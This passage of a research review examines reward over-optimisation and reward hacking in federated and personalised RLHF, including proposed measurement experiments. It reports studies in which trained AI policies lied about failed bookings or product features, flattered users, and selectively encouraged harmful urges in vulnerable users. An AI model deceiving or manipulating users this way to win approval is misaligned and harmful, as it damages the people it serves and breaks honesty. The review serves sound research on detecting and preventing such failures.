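The factor s rescales the explicit term to the average size of the implicit term, and the weight w rises from 0.5 to 1.5 during training. In each round, the client first trains its private components with the shared adapter frozen, then trains the shared adapter with the private components frozen.

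The reward head may reduce the policy's drift from the reference policy. If both terms favour the preferred answer and are equally large after rescaling, at w = 1.5 the policy supplies only 40% of the total difference, so it can reach the same loss with a smaller change. If the head gets a comparison wrong, the policy has to move further to compensate. Zhu and colleagues did not report KL divergence, so it is unclear which effect was larger.

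The metric was how often a policy gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in held-out comparisons. The table gives the results for DistilGPT2, which has 82 million parameters.

| Clients and data | FedDPO | Best other method | FedPDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 clients, film reviews | 82.73% | 83.40% | 87.41% |
| 10 clients, film reviews | 76.45% | 80.43% | 85.23% |
| 3 clients, secure code | 93.49% | 95.21% | 96.92% |
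| 11 clients, secure code | 84.09% | 88.25% | 92.80% |
| 3 clients, a different dataset each | 68.30% | 70.61% | 73.44% |

In tests on film reviews with 10 clients, removing the reward head lowered accuracy to 81.94%, and removing the feature-adjusting network lowered it to 82.44%. The gains were consistent across datasets, and a 1.1-billion-parameter model gave similar results.

These results do not measure over-optimisation, because nobody judged answers written by the policies. Rafailov and colleagues found that this kind of accuracy had little or no relation to the quality of a DPO model's answers. The clients also disagreed less than the set-up suggests. In the film-review data, the preferred text is always the more positive one, and Zhu and colleagues divided the comparisons among clients by how clear-cut they were. Some clients therefore had easier comparisons than others, but their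 preferences did not conflict.

DPO also outperformed PPO with every baseline method, but this is weak evidence about clients that run reinforcement learning against their own reward models. All the PPO clients shared one frozen, general-purpose reward model and trained on stored answers instead of generating new ones.

Averaging can offer little protection in this design because each client shares only about 0.3 million of the roughly 39 million parameters it trains. More than 99% of the trained parameters are left out of the average, along with any exploitation of the client's reward model errors that they encode.

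### FedMOA: different rewards under GRPO

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a variant of PPO that samples several answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. It does not need the network that PPO uses to predict rewards, so it suits clients with limited memory. *FedMOA* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2026) used it to train clients with different rewards. All the clients rewarded correct answers, but some also rewarded a particular format, others the right number of tags, and some both.

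In a first test with fixed reward weights, the format and tag rewards quickly approached their maximum, while the reward for correct answers stayed much lower and fluctuated. Clients in FedMOA therefore adjust the weights during training. A client raises an objective's weight when two successive gradients for that objective point in similar directions, and lowers it when they point in opposite directions. The server groups clients by task and gives more influence to those with a low weight on correctness, assuming they have already made good progress on it.

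The baseline, FedGRPO, uses fixed reward weights and plain federated averaging. The table shows the percentage of test problems that the averaged policy solved, with the average for the clients' local policies in brackets. The policies started from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Clients | Test | FedGRPO | FedMOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same data, different rewards | GSM8K | 72.9 (72.4) | 74.9 (72.0) |
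| | MATH | 65.8 (64.9) | 67.0 (64.6) |
| | HumanEval (code) | 53.7 (50.4) | 55.5 (51.0) |
| Different data and rewards | GSM8K | 72.3 (69.6) | 72.4 (69.6) |
| | MATH | 62.6 (58.7) | 64.8 (60.0) |
| | HumanEval (code) | 50.6 (45.7) | 52.4 (49.0) |

FedMOA's improvements over the baseline are modest. Each gain on HumanEval amounts to three more of its 164 problems.

The difference between averaged and local policies is more relevant to reward hacking. The averaged policy solved more problems in all twelve comparisons in the table, as one would expect if averaging cancelled errors specific to each client. The test answers provide a gold standard, since a policy can't get them right just by learning the format or tags. But the gap could also have other causes. Wang and colleagues chose the best global checkpoint by its validation score, which favours the averaged policy, and with mixed data that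 policy also benefited from clients that had trained on other subjects.

They conclude that reward hacking did not drive the gains, because answers stayed the same length or became shorter as the rewards rose. This is evidence against padding, but a policy can exploit a format reward without writing more. The improvement in correct answers is better evidence that the policy did not simply learn to exploit the format and tag rewards. But training lasted only three rounds, and choosing the best checkpoint would hide a later decline, so the experiment can't show when performance would start to fall.

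The server's rule for weighting clients could also undo some of the protection that averaging provides. The server would give more influence to clients with a low weight on correctness. A low weight can mean that a client has nearly finished learning, but it can also mean that its gradients keep changing direction because its reward is noisy. The formula is also very sensitive to this weight. A client with a correctness weight of 0.2 counts about 20 times as much as one with 0.5. If one of ten clients had a weight of 0.2 and the others had 0.5, that client would supply 69% of the average. Averaging would then reduce the variance of client-specific errors only as much as averaging two clients equally.

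## When the reward is one user's approval

Collecting more comparisons and combining reward models both help the training score match what clients say they prefer. But people sometimes approve of answers that are bad for them. A user may give a thumbs-up to an assistant that claims to have booked a flight when the booking failed. More ratings from that user would only teach the reward model more reliably that the false claim earns approval.

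### Two kinds of error

Write g for a client's gold reward, a for the approval the client expresses on the spot, and r for the score of a reward model trained on that approval. Then

r − g = (r − a) + (a − g).

The first bracket is the reward model's error in predicting approval. It includes the error from training on few comparisons, and it shrinks as the client supplies more. The second is the gap between what the client approves of and what serves the client, which more comparisons do not reduce.

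In the Gaussian model of selection, suppose the user's approval has a correlation of ρₐ with the gold reward. Suppose also that the reward model equals approval plus independent noise, whose variance is c/n times that of approval, where c is a constant and n is the number of comparisons. The reward model's correlation with the gold reward is then ρₐ/√(1 + c/n). With ρₐ = 0.7 and c = 500, this correlation is 0.63 at 2,000 comparisons, and collecting more comparisons cannot raise it above 0.7.

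This kind of ceiling only limits the gain. The gold reward falls when training produces answers that raise approval but harm the client, such as the false booking. A reward model that predicts approval more accurately is then more dangerous, because it rewards the false claim more consistently.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) gives a formal example in which the evaluator sees only part of what happened. An agent installs a driver and can then attempt a second installation, which may fail. It can also hide any error messages. If the second installation succeeds less than a third of the time, the best policy is not to attempt it. Standard RLHF never learns that policy, because the evaluator can't distinguish a hidden failure from stopping after the driver, and an occasional success earns extra approval.

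*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same kind of failure in training. A chatbot advised shoppers played by a large language model, who could not see all the products' features and rated the service straight after each conversation. Utility was −1 for a purchase that failed the shopper's requirement, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, depending on price. As PPO training on the shoppers' ratings continued, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell below zero. One trained chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

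The shoppers' own satisfaction ratings rose, so the problem was in what they approved of. If the policy had only exploited errors in the reward model, predicted approval would have risen but the shoppers' ratings would not have.

### Training on simulated users' ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how far a policy would go to win approval. They used four settings:

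| Setting | Situation | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user describes a harmful urge, such as a relapse into drinking | To encourage the urge |
| Booking assistance | A booking tool fails, and the user cannot see the error | To claim success, or steer the user away from booking |
| Action advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | To play down the risks and nudge the user towards it |
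| Political questions | A user's question reveals a political view | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training. In each round, it talked to simulated users, and another language model rated each conversation from 1 to 10 as the user would have. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, then updated the policy with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a method related to DPO that learns from single good or bad examples instead of pairs. The ratings selected the training examples directly, so errors in a separately fitted reward model cannot explain the results.

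Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. Every user in these runs rewarded it, which is unrealistic for therapy talk, where many people would object. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy-talk runs with a mixed population. Most simulated users had profiles describing them as independent, and they gave sensible ratings. The others had profiles suggesting that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded it for encouraging their harmful urges.

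Even when only 2% of users were manipulable, the policy learned to recognise them and encourage their urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In one pair of prompts that differed only in the user's character traits, the policy gave different advice. This could happen even when the profile did not call the user gullible. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (unwarranted agreement or flattery) showed no difference between the policy trained with 2% manipulable users and the original model.

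All the users in these experiments were simulated. The booking tool always failed, and the harmful choices in action advice gave users a good experience, which the researchers call unrealistic. Similar behaviour appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The experiments are good evidence that ratings can produce targeted manipulation, but they can't show how often it would happen with real users.

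### Approval ratings in deployed chatbots

ChatGPT showed a milder form of the problem in April 2025. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with memory changes and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but in OpenAI's early assessment, together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

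OpenAI also relied on users' approval when it decided to release the update, a decision it later called wrong. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but users in small live tests liked it, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. The company did not publish an experiment separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. It reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

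Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test at Meta, described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They trained one reward model on reactions from many users to predict whether an answer would receive a Love reaction (a heart emoji). They then trained policies on this reward combined with rewards for helpfulness and safety, varying the weight of the Love reward, and tested the policies on live traffic.

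| Weight on Love reward | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of Love reactions. Optimising that score won more approval but made the chatbot less helpful. The farewells probably involve both kinds of error. Users often give a Love reaction at the end of a conversation, so goodbyes really are associated with approval. But the most heavily optimised policy also said goodbye repeatedly to users who had typed gibberish, which looks more like exploitation of the reward model.

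Approval does not always affect a preference model so strongly. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude users gave more thumbs-up than average to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, judgements or actions. But best-of-N sampling against a standard preference model, with up to 32 answers, hardly changed the rate of answers that carried this risk. That model's training covered honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. The test used 360 artificial prompts and a noisy automated grader, so it could have missed a small effect.

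Comparison data also show only a weak preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three public datasets. The more agreeable answer was preferred more often than the less agreeable one, but the gap was only 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and the user was often right when the more agreeable answer was preferred. Ordinary preference data therefore seem less prone to this problem than raw reactions.

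### Personal profiles and sycophancy

Personal information that helps a model please a user may also make the model more sycophantic. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 students. They gave language models either a student's conversations or a memory profile summarising them, and asked for advice on ten conflicts. The conflicts came from Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so an answer counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user was at fault in any way.

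| Model | Sycophancy without context | Change with conversations (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may have mattered more than the personal details. Bhattacharjee and colleagues controlled for this kind of effect by comparing a synthetic user's own profile with somebody else's. In 14 models, placing a matching profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A mismatched profile made little difference, which shows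 that the match itself mattered.

Memory systems, which store short notes from earlier conversations, can have much larger effects. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) simulated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, then asked a related question, and measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer for the user's wrong one. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 did so 5.7% of the time when given the full conversation, and 18.1%, 34.3% and 41.2% of the time with three commercial memory systems. On science questions, the rates were 1.1% with the full conversation and 2.6% to 3.7% with memory.

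Bensal and colleagues attribute most of the increase to how these systems extract notes. The notes often keep the user's claim but omit the assistant's correction. A reward model that condenses a client's past choices into a short summary could lose context in the same way, but none of these studies tested one. *PersistBench* (2026) lists other ways stored notes can lead to sycophancy, including flattering the user's identity and deferring to claimed expertise.

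None of these experiments trained a policy on a personal reward. They show that existing models respond to information about who is asking, which a policy must be able to do to treat susceptible users differently.

### Whether pooling protects susceptible users

Pooling protects susceptible users only if the policy cannot distinguish them from everyone else. Suppose flattery gains one point of approval from the 2% of users who are susceptible and loses one point from the other 98%. A policy that flatters everyone loses 0.96 points on average, so training discourages flattery. But a policy that flatters only when a certain cue is present gains approval on average if the cue is more than 49 times as common among susceptible users as among the rest. A stored profile could easily contain such a cue.

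With a perfect cue, the rarity of these users only delays the damage by slowing learning. Under the KL-penalised objective, the best policy for a prompt depends only on the rewards for answers to that prompt, not on how often the prompt occurs. Rarity also makes the damage hard to detect from the average KL divergence, which is only 0.1 nats if the policy moves five nats from its starting point for 2% of users and not at all for the rest.

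A policy learns to target susceptible users only if the reward also distinguishes them from other users. If a pooled reward model has neither a user's profile nor revealing details in the conversation, it gives flattery the same low score for everyone, and the policy gains nothing by recognising who is susceptible. Leaving clients' identities out of the reward model made it serve minorities badly in the Pell Grant example, but here it protects the susceptible minority. A developer who adds user profiles to improve the reward model weakens that protection.

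Williams and colleagues point out that paid annotators provide a similar safeguard, because a policy usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it. It can exploit weaknesses that annotators share, but not those specific to one person.

A personal reward model is not diluted by other users' feedback. If the client is susceptible to flattery, the policy is rewarded every time it flatters, and it needs no cue to tell it which users to flatter. Williams and colleagues expect user-specific models to make manipulation worse, but did not test this. Scarce data might delay the problem, since a reward model needs some ratings to learn that a client likes flattery. A partly shared model may need very few, because the client only has to raise the weight on a shared feature such as agreement. Narrow feedback also adds to the risk, as the paper on Meta Reward Modeling warned.

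Pooling users' ratings does little to correct weaknesses that most users share. Nearly anyone might approve of a false booking confirmation, and the extra rewards for GPT-4o and Meta's chatbot came from many users. When a client is an organisation, its "personal" reward model still pools its members' ratings, which dilutes the influence of a few susceptible members.

### Better targets for a personal reward model

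A personal reward model could learn from ratings that a client gives after seeing how things turned out, rather than from immediate approval. Liang and colleagues tested this by simulating a shopper's purchase and its outcome before a judge rated the shopper's conversation with a chatbot. Their method can keep the simulated outcome independent of the chatbot's claims, so a false claim about a television does not improve the outcome.

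Two hundred people then shopped with chatbots trained on one kind of feedback or the other. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirements. Buyers could return what they bought, and a return counted as regret.

| Feedback used in training | First rating (1–5) | Rating after outcome | True utility | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
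| After simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so immediate approval would not have shown which chatbot was better, but the later ratings did. This is strong evidence for using delayed feedback when the outcome is clear, such as whether a television has 8K resolution.

Delayed ratings are harder to collect, but a client may need fewer of them. In the Gaussian example, 2,000 immediate ratings gave a correlation of 0.63 with the gold reward. If delayed ratings have ρₐ = 0.95, 400 of them are enough to match that correlation, and more can raise it well above the 0.7 ceiling for immediate ratings.

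Waiting does not help if the user never discovers the mistake. In the Claude data, ratings were below average for conversations in which users had acted on the assistant's advice and often regretted it, but above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs. To catch false beliefs, a client needs outside evidence, such as a fact-check or a second opinion.

The reward model could also target a user's stated goals. If a writer asks a chatbot to point out weak arguments, the reward model could score answers against that request, even if criticism earns fewer hearts. Such a client might do worse with a pooled reward model. In the Chatbot Arena data that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined, when answers responded to invalid moral claims, people tended to prefer the agreeable ones, by 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture diverse values, annotators slightly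 preferred less agreeable answers. The datasets differ in their instructions as well as their annotators, so the instructions may explain part of the gap.

Personal information can also help correct a model. In Bensal and colleagues' study, when the simulated users admitted their mistake, sycophancy on moral questions fell from 42.1% to 6.9% with the worst memory system. When users' stored beliefs were accurate, they led the models to correct 72% to 87% of their initially wrong moral answers.

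### Limits that apply to every client

A developer can also set limits that no personal reward may override, for example on lying about whether an action was completed or encouraging self-harm. An answer that breaks a limit is rejected whatever its approval score. Adding a shared safety reward to the personal one is not enough, because high approval can outweigh it. If a false booking confirmation gains three points of approval and the shared reward deducts two, the lie still has a net gain of one point. Han and colleagues suggest a similar rule for their farewells, in which the Love reward counts only when the helpfulness score is high.

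Filtering out harmful training data depends on a judge that can recognise the harm. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced harmful behaviour, but in the booking setting the policy stopped lying about success and learned to talk users out of booking instead, which was harder for the judge to recognise. Mixing in general safety data was less effective. Even at up to 75% of the training data, it did little to prevent harm in therapy conversations, although it improved scores on safety benchmarks.

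A shared judge can also reward sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write scoring rules for 20 values they expected to favour agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony. One rule rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was wrong. After 1,000 training steps, policies trained on these rules agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for policies trained on rules favouring the opposite values. The gap was 0.3 percentage points after ten steps.

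Strict limits also override legitimate differences between clients. A rule against detailed drug advice might protect a member of the public but make the assistant useless to a hospital pharmacist. Narrow rules about deception and serious harm cause less of this problem, because few clients have a good reason to want an exception.

Enforcement is hardest when each client trains its own policy, because the only person able to notice manipulation is the user whose approval the policy has already gained. A server could supply a judge that screens conversations on the client's device before they are used for training. This would keep the text private, but the server's operator would have to trust clients to run the judge, and small devices might only be able to run a weak one.

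## How over-optimisation can be measured client by client

Over-optimisation can be detected only with a standard that training did not use. A direct test for one client therefore needs a gold reward that is not used to train the reward model or to choose a checkpoint. Evaluators have to measure this reward repeatedly as the policy moves away from its starting point. Plotting the gold and proxy rewards against KL divergence from the original policy then shows where the client's gold reward peaks, how high it gets and how far it later falls, if at all, which measuring only the finished policy would not show.

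The gap between proxy and gold reward and the fall in gold reward need separate measures. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap with a capture index, which is 1 minus the gain in gold reward divided by the gain in proxy reward. The index is 0 if the whole proxy gain is real and 1 if none of it is. The paper measures the fall as the drop in gold reward from its peak to the end of training. When small Qwen and Llama policies were trained with a KL penalty, the index ended between 0.41 and 0.66, which means that about half of the proxy gain was not real. There was still almost no over-optimisation, as the gold reward never fell by more than 0.10 standard deviations.

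### Obstacles in federated training

The server cannot check a policy against comparisons that stay with the clients. Someone at each client has to judge the policy's new answers, and small clients can rarely supply enough judgements. It takes about 1,500 independent judgements at each checkpoint to reliably distinguish a win rate of 60% from one of 55%, but the average client in the Reddit benchmark described earlier has 1,304 comparisons in total.

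Small samples can also make a model seem to get worse when it hasn't. Suppose a client tests ten equally good checkpoints with 100 judgements each. Each win rate has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the highest of the ten will be about eight points too high on average. The final checkpoint will then seem about eight points worse than the peak. To avoid this, the client can use half of its judgements to choose the peak and the other half to measure the fall.

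Under secure aggregation, the server cannot test any one client's model, but it can add up wins and losses across clients. If 200 clients each judge ten answers, the average win rate has a standard error of about one percentage point. That is precise enough to detect a general decline, but the average would not reveal a decline at one client.

### What federated systems have measured

Published federated systems have used standards that are easier to obtain than a client's gold reward.

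| System | Scored by | Can reveal | Cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedBis and FedBiscuit, by Wu and colleagues | Outside judge model | Whether answers improved by a standard that the selectors did not set | Harm to a client whose preferences differ from the judge's |
| FedRLHF on film reviews, by Fan and colleagues | Training reward, on 30 fixed prompts per client | Whether training raised the reward, and how each client's sentiment and fluency scores changed | Whether anyone would prefer the reviews |
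| PluralLLM studies, by Srewa and colleagues | Group predictor that supplied the reward | How gains on new questions were divided between groups | Errors in the predictor |

None of these studies plots a client's gold reward against KL divergence. The PluralLLM studies could have come close, because their survey data record how people in each country answered many of the questions. In *APPA*, for example, Srewa and colleagues could have withheld some of those answers from the predictor and scored the policy against them throughout PPO. This would have given each country its own gold curve without new judgements.

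No published study seems to plot proxy reward against gold reward for reward models that clients train separately. *Black-Box Test-Time Personalization* simulates users with known rewards and up to 1,024 candidate answers, but it tracks regret over time rather than how the gold reward changes as a proxy's score rises.

### Personalized RewardBench

The closest existing test, *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), is based on what each user wants from an answer, though the reward models in it are general ones. It has 2,830 questions, each with a list of about five things the user wanted the answer to address. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to each question that followed the list and another that deliberately avoided it. Human raters gave the first kind 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the user's needs and the second kind about 1.5. The second kind was also slightly worse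 in general, scoring 4.3 to 4.7 for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the first.

A reward model, which is not shown the list, is correct on a pair if it prefers the answer that follows the list. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was correct on 72% to 76% of pairs, depending on the subject area. When it was shown the list, it reached 98% to 99%, so the pairs were clear. Models designed for personalisation did worse. VPL scored 58% to 67%, and PAL scored about 50%. Ma and colleagues trained these models on other users' data and had to adapt them, because the benchmark has only one question per user.

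They then tested whether these scores predict the quality of a policy's answers. They optimised a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy against six general reward models, using best-of-16 and PPO with no KL penalty. A larger Qwen model judged the answers against each user's list. The table gives averages over the three subject areas.

| Reward model | Accuracy on pairs | Score after best-of-16 | Score after PPO |
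|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | – | 0.136 | 0.136 |
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

Ma and colleagues have only weak evidence for calling accuracy on their benchmark a faithful predictor of how a reward model will steer a policy. Across six reward models, the rank correlation between accuracy and the policy's final score was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, and a random ordering would reach 0.37 about a quarter of the time. The benchmark did predict better than two earlier ones, whose correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14. The new benchmark's low correlations are mostly due to the smallest InternLM2 model, which was the least accurate but produced the second-best policy.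 Without that model, the correlation for PPO would be 0.9, so six models are too few to show how well the benchmark predicts.

The PPO results also contain a possible sign of over-optimisation. Best-of-16, which moves at most 1.8 nats from the starting policy, improved the score with every reward model, but after PPO two of the six policies scored below the starting policy on average. Other declines are visible only within subject areas. With Skywork 8B, the score rose from 0.148 to 0.361 on lifestyle questions but fell from 0.123 to 0.043 on arts and from 0.138 to 0.022 on society. Of the 18 combinations of reward model and subject area, 7 ended below their starting level.

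Ma and colleagues report only final scores, so the gold reward may have risen before it fell, or training may have been unstable. The judge agreed with human raters on 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs, but the items within those pairs differ far more obviously than two checkpoints of one policy would.

### Errors that fixed pairs miss

Accuracy on fixed pairs of answers counts every mistake equally, but optimisation favours answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly. Suppose one reward model ranks all answers correctly except that it puts the worst 1% at the top, while another ranks the best 10% correctly above the rest but orders the remaining 90% at random. The first is more accurate, yet strong optimisation against it would select the worst answers, whereas the second would still lead to answers from the best 10%.

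| Reward model | Accuracy on random pairs | Best of 10 | Best of 64 | Best of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the worst 1% on top | 98% | 82 | 52 | 8 |
| Correct only about the best 10% | 60% | 78 | 98 | over 99 |

The last three columns give the chosen answer's average percentile in gold reward, where a random answer averages 50. The reward model with 98% accuracy helps with few samples, but with 256 it nearly always selects a very bad answer. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) reports the same pattern in its analysis of win rates. Errors among the highest-scoring answers made the win rate collapse as KL grew, while ranking only the top tenth of answers correctly gave nearly the best possible result.

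Which outputs a proxy overrates also matters, even when the largest error is the same. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two proxies in an example with five possible outputs. Both overrate outputs by up to 0.9, but one overrates rare outputs and the other a common one. With the proxy that overrated rare outputs, the true reward rose from 0.31 to 0.67, then fell to 0.40 under stronger optimisation. A test set drawn from the starting policy would seldom include those outputs.

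In their rent-seeking experiments, Wang and colleagues matched a Qwen and a Llama reward model at 79.8% accuracy on held-out pairs. Policies trained against the Qwen model invented details about nonexistent books, laws and companies in 97% to 100% of tests, compared with 83% to 95% before training. Those trained against the Llama model mostly stopped answering simple factual questions and explained how to look up the answer instead. Two clients whose reward models have the same test accuracy could therefore need protection against opposite failures.

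### Locating the turning point

A more informative test uses the policy's current answers. For the best policy under a KL penalty, further optimisation raises the gold reward until the proxy and gold rewards are no longer positively correlated among the policy's current answers to the same prompt. A client can estimate how close this point is by having people compare pairs of new answers and checking how often the reward model agrees with them. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tracks this kind of agreement every 50 training steps, using a gold reward model in place of people.

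Distinguishing 55% agreement from chance takes nearly 800 comparisons. That is a lot for a small client, but about a quarter of what comparing two win rates would take. Agreement is also an imperfect substitute for correlation. If the reward model ranks most pairs correctly but greatly overrates a few very bad answers, the gold reward may already be falling while agreement is above 50%.

For best-of-N, the HedgeTune algorithm of Khalaf and colleagues calculates the turning point from a scored sample, without trying each N in turn. It converts each proxy reward to a percentile u between 0 and 1. With g(u) for the average gold reward at that percentile, it finds the N for which

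∫₀¹ g(u) · (1 + N log u) · u^(N−1) du = 0.

The left side is proportional to the change in expected gold reward as N increases. The factor 1 + N log u is positive for answers above the percentile e^(−1/N) and negative below it. For N = 64, this percentile is 98.4%, so the sign of the change depends on whether answers in roughly the top 1.6% are better than those just below.

This makes it wasteful to label answers at random. With N = 64, the chosen answer comes from the top 7% of proxy rewards 99% of the time, but a random sample of 200 answers contains only about three from the top 1.6%. A client could score thousands of answers with its reward model, which needs no human effort, and ask people to judge mainly the highest-scoring ones. It would then need to weight the judgements to account for how it selected the answers.

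Khalaf and colleagues tested the method on 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each, about ten million answers in all. They used an existing reward model for the gold scores. No client could collect that many scores from people. For a one-time calibration, they suggest using a strong language model or an expensive reward model as the standard. This would work for a client only if the model's scores reflected that client's preferences.

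Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) try to predict the gold curve before optimisation. In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, they estimate the gain at a KL divergence of d nats as A√d + Bd, where A measures how closely the proxy follows human ratings and B measures how the gain starts to bend. This has the same form as Gao and colleagues' best-of-N curve, but its coefficients come from ratings of existing answers. The forecasts beat simpler ones that left out B, but they were tested only up to 0.10 nats, and even best-of-2 uses 0.19. A negative B shows that the gain is levelling off, but Choi and colleagues warn against treating it as a prediction of a later fall.

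### An experiment that could separate the causes

Simulated clients would avoid the shortage of human judgements. Suppose there are 20 clients, and client i's gold reward is

g_i = √s · c + √(1 − s) · h_i,

where c is a general quality score from a large reward model and h_i is the client's own taste. The taste could be a random mix of scores for brevity, formality, caution and technical detail. If every part has a variance of one and is uncorrelated with the others, two clients' gold rewards have an average correlation of s. The experimenter can then set the level of disagreement directly, for example at s = 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. Each client would label n pairs according to its own gold reward, with realistic noise, and n could range from 100 to 10,000.

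| Reward model | Training data | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 20n comparisons from all clients | Standard RLHF |
| Small pooled | n comparisons, split equally among clients | Same amount of data as a local model, but mixed preferences |
| Local | n comparisons from one client | Little data, but the right target |
| Partly shared | Shared part from 20n, client's weights from n | Tests whether sharing offers the benefits of both |
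| Ensemble across clients | Mean and minimum of the 20 local models' scores | Tests protection against errors that differ between clients |
| Ensemble within a client | Five models trained on resampled versions of the client's n comparisons, with a penalty for disagreement | Tests caution without other clients' data |

The small pooled model can be used to separate the two main causes, because it differs from the full pooled model only in the amount of data, and from a local model only in whose preferences the data record. At s = 1, the small pooled and local models should perform alike, so comparing them there also tests whether the experiment works as intended.

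The best-of-N measurements could follow the experiment by Aouad and colleagues. Every client's reward model could score the same set of answers from the starting policy. But 4,096 samples reach a KL divergence of only 7.3 nats, while the log M rule puts the turning point for 200,000 pooled comparisons at about 12 nats. Measuring stronger optimisation would require PPO runs with frequent checkpoints and a frozen reference policy. KL values from PPO are not comparable with those from best-of-N, so the PPO results would need separate analysis.

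The experiment would measure each client's gold reward at every checkpoint, on prompts not used in training. The main outcomes would be the KL at which gold reward peaks (the turning point), the gain at that peak, and the fall from the peak to a final KL that is the same for all clients. If a client's gold reward is still rising at the last checkpoint, its turning point is unknown, and the analysis should not record it as the last KL. The results would include the 20 separate curves as well as averages.

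The rule predicts that at s = 1 a local model's turning point will come log 20, or about 3.0 nats, before the pooled model's. If local models still have earlier turning points and larger falls when clients disagree strongly, that would support the warning in *One Adapts to Any* about limited and narrow personal feedback. If the pooled model's gold curves instead turn down sooner as s decreases, that would support Gârbacea's claim about averaging. The most likely result is a boundary that depends on both s and n, which the experiment would locate.

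The gold rewards should come from models that share neither pretraining nor training data with the proxies. Wang and colleagues' rent-seeking study averaged two gold models and checked them with judges from another model family, which agreed with the gold models on about 86% of pairs. In further runs, clients could label pairs by immediate approval instead of gold reward, to cover users who approve of answers that harm them.

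### Checks for a deployed system

A deployed system has no known gold rewards, but other clients' reward models can provide a partial check. Yang and colleagues mention earlier work in which clients' models serve as a panel of referees. Here, a client would send answers from its starting policy and its trained policy to the other clients for scoring by their reward models. If the client's own reward model scores the trained policy's answers much higher and the others do not, the policy may be exploiting an error that only that model makes. The check needs only the average of the other clients' scores, which secure aggregation can supply. Using public prompts would keep the client's own prompts private.

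A genuine difference in preferences can look exactly like over-optimisation. Suppose client A's reward model is perfect, but half of the variance in its gold reward comes from tastes that no other client shares. Client B has the same tastes as everyone else, but errors make up half of the variance in its reward model's scores. In the Gaussian model, the other clients' scores rise half as much as the client's own score in both cases. However, A's gold reward rises by as much as its own score, while B's rises by only half as much.

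The client can reduce these false alarms by measuring, before training, how closely the scores move together. If a one-point rise in its own score normally goes with a half-point rise in the others' average, a four-point gain from training should raise that average by about two points. A rise of only half a point would suggest that training has produced answers on which the reward models agree less than before. This calibration allows for ordinary differences in taste and removes any constant bias towards a particular model's writing. Wang and colleagues found such a bias, of about 0.1 standard deviations, when a reward model and a policy came from the same model family.

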